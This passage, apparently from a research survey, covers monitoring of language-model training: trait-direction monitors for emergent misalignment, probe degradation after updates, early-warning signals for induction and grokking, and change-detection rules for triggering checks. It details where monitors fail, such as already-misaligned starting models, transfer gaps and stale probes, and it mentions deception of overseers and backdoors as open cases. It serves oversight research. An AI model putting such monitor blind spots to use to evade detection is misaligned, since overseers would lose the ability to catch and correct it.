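The seven-trait monitor mostly detected misalignment as it became visible in the models' answers. In 16 of the 24 test runs that became dangerous, the alarm first went off at the same checkpoint where the behaviour crossed the threshold. It went off earlier in 4 runs and later in 4. The average lead time was 0.4 steps, ranging from 10 steps late to 20 steps early. Because measurements were taken every 10 steps, the monitor could have been slightly early or late even when both occurred at the same checkpoint.

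Results were a little better for some combinations of model and data. On risky financial advice, the alarm came an average of 10 steps before the behaviour for Llama and 3.3 steps before it for Qwen, but gave no advance warning for Mistral or Gemma. All five false alarms came in runs that later became dangerous, so an examiner who acted on them would only have been early. The alarm never went off in the 12 runs that stayed safe.

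This makes the monitor useful mainly as a replacement for frequent behavioural tests. Testing one checkpoint requires 72 written answers and two GPT-4o judgements of each, whereas the monitor requires one pass over 115 prompts. To have time to intervene before the behaviour appears, an examiner needs a signal of an earlier stage in its development, such as the previous-token heads that precede induction.

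### Calibration and its limits

Calibration takes far more work than monitoring. Nghiem and colleagues don't report GPU-hours, but their design implies 12 fine-tuning runs and 156 behavioural tests per model, with about 11,000 answers and 22,000 judgements. The monitor saves tests overall only if it later replaces more than 156, which would take at least another 12 runs of the same length. A company that fine-tunes the same model repeatedly could reach that point, but one planning a single short run would do better to test every checkpoint directly.

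The monitor's threshold may need recalibrating even after modest changes. When GPT-4.1 reworded the instructions used to find the trait directions, the monitor's miss rate rose from 1.8 to 8.8 per cent. Its ranking of checkpoints barely changed, so most of the increase came from keeping the old threshold.

Transfer to larger models was inconsistent. A monitor calibrated on the four smaller models missed no dangerous checkpoints on Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, with a false-alarm rate of 7.4 per cent. On the 14-billion-parameter Qwen, the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint. Calibrating on that model's own runs reduced the miss rate to 16.4 per cent.

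Monitors calibrated on LoRA runs missed 21.7 per cent of dangerous checkpoints under full fine-tuning and raised no false alarms. A lower threshold would have reduced the miss rate to 8.9 per cent, but that threshold was chosen using the test labels, which an examiner wouldn't have during a live run.

The monitor never went off when fine-tuning started from a model that was already misaligned. It measures movement away from the starting point, so a model that is dangerous at the start can stay dangerous without drifting. Recalibrating it did not produce a reliable alternative.

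Nghiem and colleagues tested only supervised fine-tuning, so they leave open whether the same directions would reveal misalignment in reinforcement learning. They also didn't test models with deliberately hidden backdoors or models that recognise when someone is evaluating them.

### When a probe goes stale

Like probes, trait directions come from one checkpoint, so further training can make them inaccurate even if the model still represents the property.

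In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) measured how often linear probes degrade when developers update a finished model. The study used Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B, with probes at six layers for four properties: harmful requests, high-stakes situations, personal information, and prompts the model should refuse. Duan fitted the probes to the original model and applied them unchanged to 12 updated versions. A probe counted as badly degraded if its AUC fell by at least 0.05, and as unusable if its AUC was below 0.70.

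Quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, badly degraded 1.9 per cent of the probes and made none unusable. LoRA fine-tuning badly degraded 43 per cent, and QLoRA, which combines LoRA with a quantized model, badly degraded 54 per cent. Each kind of fine-tuning made about 14 per cent of the probes unusable.

How often a probe showed a large drop depended on the property it tested for as well as on the update. Across all updates, the personal-information probes showed a large drop in 57 per cent of tests, compared with 8 per cent for the refusal probes. Some of the fine-tuning concerned refusals, yet the refusal probes rarely showed a large drop, so training a behaviour doesn't necessarily make a probe for it stale.

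In most cases the updated activations still contained the information. New probes fitted to them recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost performance in the 42 cases Duan examined. Fitting a new probe requires labelled examples, but Duan also found a repair that uses only unlabelled prompts. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a map *A* that turns the new activations into approximations of the old ones. The old probe then takes *A*·*h* as input instead of the new activation *h*.

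Fitting a map between old and new activations repaired all 111 stale probes in a set of 216 tests. A probe counted as repaired if it recovered half its lost AUC, which is fairly lenient, but probes typically recovered much more. The personal-information probes returned to an AUC of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 originally. Maps fitted to mismatched pairs failed, so the method depends on matching each prompt's old and new activations.

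Duan recommends rechecking monitoring probes after every fine-tuning, and developed a method for choosing which to recheck first. The method predicts how much accuracy each probe will lose from information available before the update has been tested, such as the layer, the kind of update and the geometry of the original activations. When only 30 per cent of the probes could be rechecked, it identified up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than simpler methods did.

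An examiner could apply the same repair during a training run by keeping the reference checkpoint and running it and the current checkpoint on the same prompts. But Duan compared finished models with their updated versions, not successive checkpoints of one run. Early pretraining can reorganise a model far more thoroughly than LoRA does, and if the reference checkpoint never represented a property, the examiner has nothing to align.

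The repair could also remove the drift that the examiner wants to detect, because the map makes new activations resemble old ones. It is safer to calculate drift from the original activations and use the realigned ones only for the probe. Occasional tests with fresh labels are still necessary to confirm that the probe works.

### A signal for the formation of clusters

Yang followed altered training runs with an indicator that measures whether a model's activations are close to separating into clusters. The indicator needs no labels or chosen direction.

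Yang fits a mixture of *K* round clusters to the activations. They share a precision β, which is one divided by the variance of each cluster. Suppose all the cluster centres sit together at the mean of the activations. The curvature of the fitting loss when the centres move apart along direction *i* is

(β/*K*)(1 − βσᵢ²),

where σᵢ² is the variance of the activations in that direction. While this is positive, separating the centres makes the fit worse. It first becomes negative in the direction with the largest variance, σ₁², once β exceeds β_c = 1/σ₁². The signal is the ratio β/β_c, and separation becomes favourable when it passes 1. If the largest variance is 4, for instance, this happens when the clusters' own variance falls below 4.

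Yang tested the signal on grokking, using 15 small networks trained on modular addition. In every run the ratio passed 1 between steps 34 and 60. Twelve of the networks later generalised, taking an average of 1,250 to 38,150 steps depending on the settings. The other three, trained without weight decay (which steadily pulls the weights towards zero), had not generalised by step 50,000.

An alarm at the crossing would therefore have come very early, but it could not have shown which networks would generalise. Yang interprets the crossing as the point at which generalisation becomes possible, and finds that the wait that follows depends strongly on weight decay. The wait was 8,900 steps at one setting and about 147,000 with a tenth of that weight decay. Predicting the timing therefore depends mostly on knowing the weight decay, which the engineers chose before training began.

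The signal may be more useful for detecting damage to a model's representations. Yang reports that in an image network whose representations gradually collapsed, the signal changed eight epochs (passes through the training data) before a measure of clustering accuracy did. The quick responses to altered training described earlier also suggest this, but they come from single runs and don't show how often the signal would raise a false alarm across many ordinary runs.

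The signal is also harder to use on language models. In one layer of Pythia-160M, the variance in the widest direction is about 380 times the average. That makes β_c so low that the ratio starts above 1, and no crossing is visible. Yang could observe a crossing only while training a sparse autoencoder on those activations, so anyone applying the signal directly to a language model would need a different rule for when to raise an alarm.

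## Signals that come before a transition

The trait monitor that Nghiem and colleagues built gave almost no advance warning. A signal that changes well before a transition would let the examiner schedule closely spaced checks around the expected step, or stop the run before the model acquires the capability.

### What a fair test requires

A signal can precede every transition and still be useless. For example, an alarm that goes off at step 1 of every run would precede every transition with the longest possible lead time, but its flaw would only show up in runs where the transition never happens.

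Howe therefore argues that researchers should report lead time together with a false-alarm rate, the share of runs without the capability that still set off the alarm. An alarm in one of these runs might have been right if the run ended too early, because the capability might have formed later. It is better to train some models that cannot acquire the capability, either because the training data never rewards it or because the architecture can't support it.

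A high correlation between alarm times and transition times also doesn't show that an alarm can forecast transitions. An alarm that always goes off 10 steps after the transition ranks the runs perfectly from earliest to latest but gives no warning beforehand.

Researchers also need to choose the threshold, the forecasting formula and the definition of the transition before they train the test models. Otherwise they can try many versions and report the one that worked. Howe at first dated a transition to the step where a score reached half of its maximum for that run. One unusually high score late in a run was enough to make this date unreliable. The definition also can't be used during a live run, when nobody knows the maximum yet. The later experiments use fixed thresholds instead.

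### Forecasting induction from an earlier head

Howe applied these rules to induction, using the previous-token head as the signal. The study is a single-author preprint that covers one capability in very small models, but its tests are stricter than most in this field.

The main experiment used the thirty small models mentioned earlier, two-layer transformers that differed only in their random seeds. They learned an artificial language in which each token depended on the one before it, and passages repeated at varying distances so that induction was useful. The alarm went off when a head in the first layer reached a previous-token score of 0.10. Induction counted as present once repetition improved the model's predictions by at least 2 nats in two consecutive tests.

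The alarm came 825 to 1,125 steps before induction appeared, with a median of 975 steps, about 15 per cent of the time induction took to appear. Runs with earlier alarms also tended to have earlier transitions. The rank correlation between alarm time and transition time was 0.977, where 1 means the runs fall in the same order on both.

For comparison, Howe tested an alarm based on the training loss, choosing its threshold with hindsight to give it the best chance. Its rank correlation was also 0.977, but its median lead time was only 50 steps, and in the worst case it was 25 steps late. The small improvement in copying before the main jump did not help predict when the jump would happen (correlation −0.03).

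An examiner can also estimate when induction will appear without measuring any signal during the run. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) found in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* that a simple equation combining batch size and context size predicts when induction heads form, regardless of model size. Such an equation gives the same forecast for all 30 of these runs, but induction appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, so even the best single forecast would be off by up to 875 steps.

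The signal narrows the forecast considerably. Howe used 15 runs to calibrate a forecast interval about 300 steps wide, and it contained the transition in all of the other 15 runs. But the equation is available before training starts, so an examiner could use it to decide when to begin watching the signal closely.

Howe then ran two blind tests, publishing the rule before training the test models. The rule predicted that induction would form 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. In a wider model with less repetition in its training text, all ten transitions fell inside that interval. In a new language of the same type, nine out of ten did. Each test also included three runs in which induction could not form, and none of these triggered the alarm. Howe designed, ran and scored all of these tests without the safeguard of an outside group holding the test data.

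### A language built to cause false alarms

Howe also trained ten models on the original language without repetition, so the models gained nothing from induction. The previous-token score never rose above 0.061, and there were no false alarms. Howe had expected the previous-token head to form anyway, but in that language the current token alone is enough to predict the next one, so a model gains nothing by attending to the token before it.

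Howe then designed a trap language in which the next token also depends on the previous one, so a previous-token head is useful even if the model never learns induction. In all ten runs where induction could not form, the alarm still went off, between steps 650 and 4,400.

The revised alarm also requires a behavioural sign, a slight improvement in copying. It goes off only if this improvement and the previous-token score both pass their thresholds at the same test. It gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs. In ten other runs, where induction did form, it put the transitions in exactly the right order, with a median lead time of 1,900 steps. The behavioural sign alone was not reliable, as it gave brief false alarms in two of those runs.

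Ten runs are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 26 per cent, ten runs would produce no false alarms about 5 per cent of the time. Howe counts 33 blocked runs across all the experiments with no false alarms from the appropriate version of the rule. If runs from such different setups can be pooled, the corresponding rate falls from 26 to about 9 per cent.

Ordinary text is probably closer to the trap language than to the first language. Knowing the previous token helps a model with many things besides induction, such as recognising a word that has been split into two tokens. A previous-token head in a real pretraining run is therefore weak evidence that induction is coming, unless the examiner also sees a change in the model's behaviour.

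### The proportional rule and its spacing

The 975-step forecast depends on how fast the model learns. Howe found that halving the learning rate made the gap between signal and transition 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long.

The ratio between the two times was much steadier. Across 80 runs, the signal came at a median of 84.3 per cent of the steps needed to reach the transition, which gives the rule

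*t*(transition) ≈ 1.19 × *t*(signal).

If the signal appears at step 10,000, for example, the rule predicts a transition at about step 11,900.

Howe found this pattern after seeing the data, so it needed a separate test. Under the new rule, the transition would come at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the signal. In five new runs at a learning rate not used before, the ratios were all between 1.16 and 1.23. This is encouraging, but even if the range captured only 55 per cent of transitions, all five would fall within it about 5 per cent of the time. Howe has no established explanation for the ratio.

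There is also reason to doubt that it applies to Pythia. Howe reports that the signal led induction by one to eight checkpoints across the five sets of Pythia checkpoints. Induction formed between steps 512 and 1,000, so wherever the lead was two or more checkpoints, the signal was present by step 256. In those cases, the transition came at more than twice the step of the signal, well outside the range.

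If the rule does hold, each reading must come at no more than 1.19 times the step of the one before for the examiner to be sure of seeing the signal before the transition. Suppose the signal appears immediately after a reading at step *t*. The transition then comes at about 1.19*t*, so the examiner needs another reading by that step.

This means about four readings per doubling of the step count, because ln 2/ln 1.19 ≈ 4. Going from step 1 to step 143,000, the length of the Pythia runs, takes 69 readings after the first. To allow for the lower limit of 1.11, the examiner needs about seven readings per doubling, or 114 over the same range.

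Few examiners would start at step 1, so the table counts readings after a first one at step 100. The percentages are the chance that at least one reading falls between the signal and the transition, assuming the signal is equally likely to appear at any point on a logarithmic scale.

| Ratio between successive readings | Readings after step 100, up to step 143,000 | Chance if the transition comes at 1.19 times the signal | Chance if it comes at 1.11 times |
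|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 25% | 15% |
| √2, about 1.41 | 21 | 50% | 30% |
| 1.19 | 42 | 100% | 60% |
| 1.11 | 70 | 100% | 100% |

A doubling schedule would therefore miss the warning three times out of four. Evenly spaced readings do better later in the run, because the gap between signal and transition grows with the step count. With a reading every 1,000 steps, the examiner would see a signal before its transition whenever the signal appears after about step 5,300, or after about step 9,100 with the lower ratio.

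A spacing ratio of 1.19 guarantees only that the examiner sees the signal by the time of the transition, and in the worst case both appear in the same reading. Preserving at least half of the lead time requires a ratio of about 1.095, or nearly eight readings per doubling. A previous-token score takes little enough compute to run this often, but the spacing isn't meant for compute-heavy checks such as training a sparse autoencoder.

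### Critical slowing down and shared fluctuations

Someone who doesn't know which attention head to watch needs a more general signal. One candidate, from ecology and physics, is critical slowing down. As some systems approach a tipping point, they recover more and more slowly from small disturbances.

Suppose a quantity *x* has a resting value of 0 and returns to it at a rate proportional to its displacement:

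d*x*/d*t* = −*κx*, so *x*(*t*) = *x*(0)e^(−*κt*).

The recovery time is 1/*κ*, so if *κ* falls from 0.1 to 0.01 per step, the recovery time rises from 10 steps to 100. Random disturbances then accumulate for longer before they die away. If their strength stays the same, the variance of *x* is proportional to 1/*κ*, so it grows tenfold. Successive readings of *x* also become more alike. An observer can measure both effects before *κ* reaches zero at the tipping point.

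Other transitions give no such warning. A system may have two stable states and jump from one to the other when a disturbance carries it over the barrier between them. In that case *κ* can stay well above zero right up to the jump.

*From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (Hennick and Corlouer, 2026) adapts these ideas to neural networks. The method records the loss on each of a fixed set of examples at regular intervals and keeps the most recent readings. It then uses these readings to compute a covariance matrix, which measures how strongly the losses on each pair of examples rise and fall together. The warning signal, called the spectral heat capacity, is the variance of that matrix's eigenvalues.

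If the losses on four examples fluctuate independently, each with variance 1, the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix are all 1, and the variance of the eigenvalues is 0. If the four losses instead rise and fall identically, the eigenvalues are 4, 0, 0 and 0, and their variance is 3. A second measure, the participation ratio, estimates the number of independent patterns of fluctuation. For eigenvalues λ, it equals (Σλ)²/Σλ², which is 4 in the first case and 1 in the second.

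A new skill should improve predictions on many examples at once, so their losses should start to fluctuate together when the optimizer begins to move the weights in a direction that affects them all. This correlation could appear before the weights have moved far enough for the skill to work. Measuring it requires only the losses on the chosen examples, not extra gradients.

Hennick and Corlouer tested the method on deep linear networks (networks whose layers only multiply and add), grokking, induction heads and emergent misalignment, and they report early signals in all four. However, they already knew that each setting contained a transition, and Howe points out that they don't report lead times, a false-alarm rate or a comparison with simpler signals. So it is unclear how often the signal would rise during a stretch of training with no transition. Ordinary learning could also raise it,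 because losses that fall steadily over the same period covary.

Experience in other fields suggests that false alarms could be a serious problem. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*, identified classes of systems that always show the usual warning signs despite having no critical transitions.

Widely spaced readings can also hide a real warning. The review *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* explains that readings must be close enough together to track the system's recovery from small disturbances. In the example above, with *κ* at 0.01, readings 10 steps apart have a correlation of about 0.90. At 1,000 steps, it is practically zero, so checkpoints saved that far apart could not show that successive readings were becoming more alike. *How one might miss early warning signals of critical transitions*, a study of currency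 markets, adds that the period before a transition may be too short for the warning to reach statistical significance, however large the transition is.

Howe tested a different spectral signal on grokking, also without specifying in advance what it should detect. In the first round of validation, its lead time was 34,200 steps. It then failed a test with rules fixed beforehand, giving false alarms in new runs that could not generalise. Closer inspection showed that it had mostly been responding to the changes Howe had made to training to speed up or delay grokking. This doesn't refute Hennick and Corlouer's method, which measures something else, but it shows that a signal can have a long lead time without forecasting anything.

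### Signals before grokking

Grokking is a popular subject for early-warning research because the wait before generalisation is long and small models are quick to train. Several signals reliably change during that wait, but most of them also change in models that never generalise.

One signal measures how much the order of training batches matters. A researcher takes a small step on batch A and then on batch B, repeats this from the same starting point in the opposite order, and compares the resulting weights. A large difference means the loss surface is strongly curved. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026) reports that this signal rose 600 to 1,600 steps before generalisation in all 12 runs that grokked. It also reached 30 to 50 times its starting level on two tasks on which the models never generalised. On the tasks where they did generalise,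 it eventually reached more than 500 times its starting level, but early on the signal looked alike in both groups.

This signal doesn't precede generalisation by a fixed ratio either. Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, measured it in models learning SCAN, a task that turns commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The models generalised at 1.8 to 38 times the step at which the signal rose. In two runs with the same settings, the signal rose at step 1,500, but one model generalised at step 4,000 and the other at step 16,000. Slower learning generally meant proportionally more warning, whereas in Howe's rule the proportion is constant.

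Another signal is the spectral entropy of the model's activations, which is the logarithm of the effective rank divided by the logarithm of the number of dimensions. Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, found that it fell below about 0.61 before generalisation in all ten runs of a one-layer transformer, with an average lead time of 1,020 steps. With 128 dimensions, a value of 0.61 would correspond to an effective rank of about 19. But spectral entropy also collapsed in simpler networks without attention, and those networks did not grok.

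Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026) measured false alarms in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*. They recorded the probabilities a model gave the correct answers on 100 fixed examples, fitted a simple linear model to how these probabilities changed over a short period, and raised an alarm when the fit became much worse than usual. The test set had 5 runs that grokked and 12 that did not.

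| Alarm rule | Grokking runs detected | False alarms in other runs | Median lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error above 5 times its baseline | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 | 1,774 steps |
| Error above 10 times its baseline in two consecutive windows | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 | 1,068 steps |
| Error above 20 times its baseline | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 | Not reported |

With the middle rule, only four of the ten alarms were followed by grokking. The same rule detected nothing in another group of runs with different random seeds. The signal had a high AUC, about 93 per cent, but a good ranking doesn't help much during a live run unless someone can choose a working threshold in advance.

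### Separate signals for separate skills

Large language models learn many skills at once, so an examiner would ideally have a warning for each one. Billa (2026), in *Anatomy of Capability Emergence*, tested whether effective rank could provide these warnings. Five small transformers, with 405,000 to 85 million weights, each learned eight tasks at three levels of difficulty. Billa measured effective rank separately on examples from each task and checked whether the rank or the model's performance changed first.

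The models learned easy tasks, such as copying, within about 1,000 steps, while the whole network was still reorganising. Addition, modular arithmetic, sorting and multiplication were harder and took longer. On these four tasks, effective rank changed before the ability appeared in every case for the two smallest models, and in three-quarters of cases for the next two sizes. The local learning coefficient, which requires more computation, did not change before the ability appeared in any of the 24 combinations of task and difficulty tested.

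These comparisons used complete curves after training had finished, so they don't show that an alarm would have worked during training. Every model also eventually learned every task, so there were no runs in which to count false alarms. Billa's attempt to predict the order in which models would learn the tasks had poor results. For pairs of tasks whose order differed between model sizes, early effective rank predicted the right order only 26 per cent of the time, worse than guessing.

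The signals for individual tasks did not carry over to Pythia. In the 160-million-parameter model, effective rank changed after performance did. Results for the 410-million-parameter model were mixed. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, no distinctive signal appeared around step 65,000, when its arithmetic was known to change abruptly.

Billa suggests the difference lies in the training data. The small models were trained on clearly separate tasks, and the test examples came from the same source as the training examples. Pythia was trained on ordinary text, which develops many skills together. The measurements were also less precise, with as few as 16 prompts for some skills. For the largest model, Billa used 17 checkpoints between steps 50,000 and 80,000, almost 1,900 steps apart on average. In the smallest of the other models, the typical lead time was about 700 steps, so a warning of that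 length could have fallen between two checkpoints.

### Capabilities without a known precursor

Induction is an unusually favourable case because researchers already knew that it depends on a previous-token head. Nobody has a comparable account of how a model would learn to deceive its overseers, so there is no known component to watch. Finding one would require training models that acquire this tendency, saving many checkpoints, and working backwards from the point where it appears.

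A candidate precursor would need testing in runs where the disposition cannot form. To block induction, Howe removed repetition from the data or removed a layer from the model. It's far less clear what to remove to block deception. A developer also typically trains a large model only once, without a blocked version for comparison. Howe suggests building a collection of blocked runs. This would cost much less with small models, but an alarm developed on them might not work on a large one.

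Even a well-tested alarm can fail when engineers change how they train a model. In Howe's grokking experiments, a forecast that combined several measurements gave a median warning of 10,400 steps under the original settings, with few or no false alarms. Some of those measurements tracked the overall size of the weights. Holding the weights at a size where ordinary runs never generalised disrupted the measurements that had prevented false alarms. The models still learned, but the warning disappeared.

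A general signal like Hennick and Corlouer's doesn't require knowing the precursor, but the examiner still has to choose the examples on which to measure the loss. If none of them involve the new capability, there is no reason to expect their losses to start moving together, and the signal may stay flat while the capability forms.

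## Rules for triggering an expensive check

To act on a signal during a live run, an examiner needs a rule for when its readings justify an expensive check. Readings vary even when nothing important is happening, so a rule that reacts quickly to real changes will also give more false alarms. Combining several readings reduces this trade-off.

### A threshold on each reading

The simplest rule is to run a check whenever a reading exceeds a fixed threshold. Suppose an examiner measures how far a model's activations have moved since the previous reading, and rescales the results so that in healthy training they have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the readings are independent and normally distributed, about one in 740 will exceed a threshold of 3 by chance. With a reading every 10 steps, a run as long as Pythia's (143,000 steps) would produce 14,300 readings and about 19 false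 alarms.

This rule works well for sudden, large changes. A jump of 5 would set off the alarm at the next reading 98 per cent of the time. But if the average rises only from 0 to 1 and stays there, one reading in 44 exceeds 3, so the alarm takes about 440 steps on average to go off. Raising the threshold to 4 would reduce false alarms to about one every two runs, but the average delay for this change would grow to about 7,400 steps.

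A fixed threshold works less well for the total distance from an early reference step, because the alarm may stay on once accumulated drift passes the threshold. Nghiem and colleagues' single-axis alarm did much the same in their long harmless run.

### Drift accumulated since the last check

One solution is to measure drift from the last check instead of from the start. The examiner adds up the movement at each reading, runs a check when the total reaches *K*, and then resets the total to zero. If *K* is 1 and the activations move by 0.02 per reading, a check runs every 50 readings. If they start moving by 0.05, a check runs every 20, whereas a fixed schedule would keep the same interval.

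The examiner can add up the length of every movement the activations make or measure their straight-line distance from the last checked state. If the activations move away by 0.5 and then return, the lengths add up to 1 but the distance is 0. Adding up lengths is better for catching transient states, though it also counts random movement back and forth.

*LayerCheck* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of rule to decide when to save parts of a model during fine-tuning. At every step, the program divides the average size of each layer's weight changes by the average size of its weights, and adds the result to the layer's running total. When the total reaches a threshold, normally 0.001, the program saves the layer with its optimizer state and resets the total.

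The threshold rises and falls with the learning rate. A lower learning rate makes each update smaller, so a constant threshold would trigger fewer saves as the rate fell. The program also saves any layer that has gone 1,000 steps without a save. It doesn't save layers selectively during the first 200 steps, and it keeps one full checkpoint as a fallback.

In a fine-tuning run of 1,692 steps on Qwen 2.5 7B, the program saved data at only 277 steps and wrote 1.2 TB, compared with 180 TB for saving the full state at every step. A threshold ten times higher reduced the 1.2 TB to 0.4 TB, and one ten times lower increased it to 9.4 TB. Tracking the weight changes added almost nothing to the training time.

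LayerCheck is designed to recover from crashes by combining the latest saved copy of each layer, even though these copies come from different steps. Sun and colleagues restarted one run from such mixtures three times, and its final loss was within 0.54 per cent of an uninterrupted run's. But a mixture is poorly suited to internal checks, because the model never had that combination of weights during training. It could, for example, pair an induction head with a version of its previous-token head from hundreds of steps earlier.

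An examiner who borrowed this rule could save the whole model whenever any layer crossed its threshold. For the Qwen run, 277 copies of the weights would take about 4 TB. Tracking activations as well as weights would also make sense, since weight changes were a poorer guide to misalignment in Nghiem and colleagues' comparison.

The main weakness of accumulated drift is that it doesn't distinguish unusual movement from ordinary movement. If healthy training moves the activations by 0.02 at every reading, the rule in the first example runs a check every 50 readings. The rule limits how much change can build up unexamined, but it isn't a good test of whether something new is happening.

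### The cumulative sum

A cumulative-sum test, often called CUSUM, takes ordinary movement into account. The examiner subtracts an allowance *k*, set a little above the healthy average, from each reading *x*ₙ and adds what is left to a running sum that can't fall below zero:

*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + *x*ₙ − *k*).

The alarm goes off when *S*ₙ exceeds a threshold *H*. Healthy readings are mostly below the allowance, so they keep pulling the sum back towards zero. If readings stay above the allowance, the sum grows even when no single reading is unusual.

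In the invented series below, drift per reading averages about 2 in healthy training and about 3 after a change between readings 6 and 7. The allowance is 2.5, halfway between the two averages.

| Reading | Drift | Drift minus 2.5 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.6 | −0.9 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.8 | −0.7 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 2.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 6 | 2.0 | −0.5 | 0 |
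| 7 | 3.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 8 | 2.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 9 | 3.4 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 0.3 | 2.0 |
| 11 | 3.3 | 0.8 | 2.8 |

The alarm goes off at reading 9, the third after the change, with *H* = 1.5, and at reading 11 with *H* = 2.5. Lowering *H* to 0.8 would cause a false alarm at reading 3. A threshold on single readings can't separate the two periods here, because the highest reading, 3.5, came before the change.

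The next table compares the two rules over longer periods. It assumes that readings are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and that a change raises their average from 0 to 1. The allowance is 0.5, and the cumulative-sum figures come from a standard approximation used in industrial quality control.

| Rule | Average readings between false alarms | Average readings to detect the change |
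|---|---|---|
| Single reading above 3 | 740 | 44 |
| Single reading above 4 | 31,600 | 740 |
| Cumulative sum above 3 | 119 | 6 |
| Cumulative sum above 5 | 940 | 10 |
| Cumulative sum above 8 | 19,100 | 16 |

Raising *H* by 1 adds about two readings to the delay but makes false alarms about 2.7 times rarer. This makes the cumulative sum much better than a single-reading threshold at detecting small, lasting changes. A single-reading threshold can be slightly faster at detecting a very large jump, and an examiner can easily use both.

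### Skipping readings while the evidence is low

The cumulative-sum test requires a reading at every interval. Measuring activation drift takes so little compute that this is hardly a problem, but other signals require thousands of samples or many written answers for each reading. Quickest change detection, a branch of statistics, studies how to detect a change in a data stream with as little delay as possible for a given false-alarm rate. Some of its methods also reduce the number of readings.

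In *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control*, Banerjee and Veeravalli (2011) penalized each reading taken before the change they wanted to detect. One of their examples is a battery-powered sensor that monitors a bird habitat for months and switches on more power-hungry equipment when the birds arrive. An examiner who uses a small probe to decide when to train a sparse autoencoder has a similar problem.

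Their rule keeps an estimate *p* of the probability that the change has already happened. It assumes that a change that hasn't happened yet has the same small probability ρ of happening at each interval. If the examiner skips a reading, *p* rises slightly to

*p̃* = *p* + (1 − *p*)ρ.

If the examiner takes a reading *x*, the rule also multiplies the odds of a change by *L*(*x*), which is how many times more probable *x* is after the change than before it. The examiner skips the next reading if *p* is below a lower threshold *B*, and declares a change if *p* exceeds an upper threshold *A*.

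Suppose ρ is 0.01 and *B* is 0.2. Starting from *p* = 0, the examiner skips 23 readings and takes the 24th. If that reading is twice as likely after a change as before it, *p* rises to 0.35 and the examiner takes the next one too. If it is half as likely, *p* falls to 0.12 and the examiner skips the next ten.

In simulations with normally distributed readings, this rule skipped up to 70 per cent of the readings before the change while keeping the average delay within 10 per cent of the delay when every reading is taken. Banerjee and Veeravalli also found that, for most practical settings, the two thresholds can be chosen separately, *A* to limit false alarms and *B* to limit the number of readings. They later named the rule DE-Shiryaev (DE for data-efficient).

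The difficulty for an examiner is choosing ρ, because nobody knows how likely a transition is at each step of training. Banerjee and Veeravalli (2012), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings*, removed the need for this estimate by adapting the cumulative sum. Their DE-CuSum rule works like this:

1. Start with *W*₀ = 0.
2. If *W*ₙ is zero or more, take the next reading and set *W*ₙ₊₁ = *W*ₙ + ln *L*(*x*ₙ₊₁). If the result is below a floor of −*c*, raise it to −*c*.
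3. If *W*ₙ is negative, skip the next reading and set *W*ₙ₊₁ = min(*W*ₙ + μ, 0), where μ is a small positive number.
4. Declare a change when *W*ₙ exceeds the threshold *H*.

The logarithm of *L* is positive when a reading favours a change and negative when it doesn't. If readings have a standard deviation of 1 and their average rises from 2 to 3, ln *L*(*x*) is exactly *x* − 2.5, the quantity in the earlier table. Applying DE-CuSum to the same series, with μ = 0.2, *H* = 1.5 and a floor too low to matter, gives:

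| Readings | Action | *W* afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Take (2.1) | −0.4 |
| 2 and 3 | Skip | −0.2, then 0 |
| 4 | Take (1.8) | −0.7 |
| 5 to 8 | Skip | −0.5, −0.3, −0.1, then 0 |
| 9 | Take (3.4) | 0.9 |
| 10 | Take (2.8) | 1.2 |
| 11 | Take (3.3) | 2.0, alarm |

The examiner takes only two of the six readings before the change, and by luck skips the misleading high value at reading 3. The alarm comes at reading 11, two readings later than with the full cumulative sum, because the rule skips the first two readings after the change.

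A smaller μ makes the rule skip more readings. Before a change, the rule takes roughly μ/(μ + *I*) of the readings in the long run, where *I* is the average evidence against a change in one healthy reading. Here *I* is 0.5, so μ = 0.2 gives about 29 per cent. Setting *H* to ln(1/α) keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α per reading. For at most one false alarm per 1,000 readings, *H* would be 6.9, which is somewhat cautious.

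In Banerjee and Veeravalli's simulations, DE-CuSum's delay increased only slightly when it took half the readings, and by about six readings when it took a quarter. Both DE-CuSum and DE-Shiryaev clearly outperformed random skipping, in which a coin toss decides whether to take each reading. The published comparisons don't include evenly spaced readings, the more natural alternative for a training run.

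The theory also assumes that the change lasts. A transient state could begin and end while the rule is skipping readings. The floor matters here because it limits each pause to about *c*/μ readings. With *c* = 1 and μ = 0.2, the rule skips at most about five readings in a row. An examiner can choose *c* and μ to suit the shortest state worth catching.

### Where training runs depart from the theory

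Banerjee and Veeravalli's results depend on independent readings whose distributions before and after the change are known. Training runs don't meet these conditions, so the delays and false-alarm rates above are optimistic.

Successive readings tend to resemble each other. If neighbouring readings have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation fades steadily over longer gaps, a long sum of them varies about 4.4 times as much as a sum of independent readings. A threshold chosen for independent readings would be much too low. Spacing readings further apart reduces the correlation but increases the delay. Another approach is to predict each reading from the previous ones and apply the cumulative sum to the prediction errors. Wang and colleagues' grokking alarm used a similar idea but still gave many false alarms.

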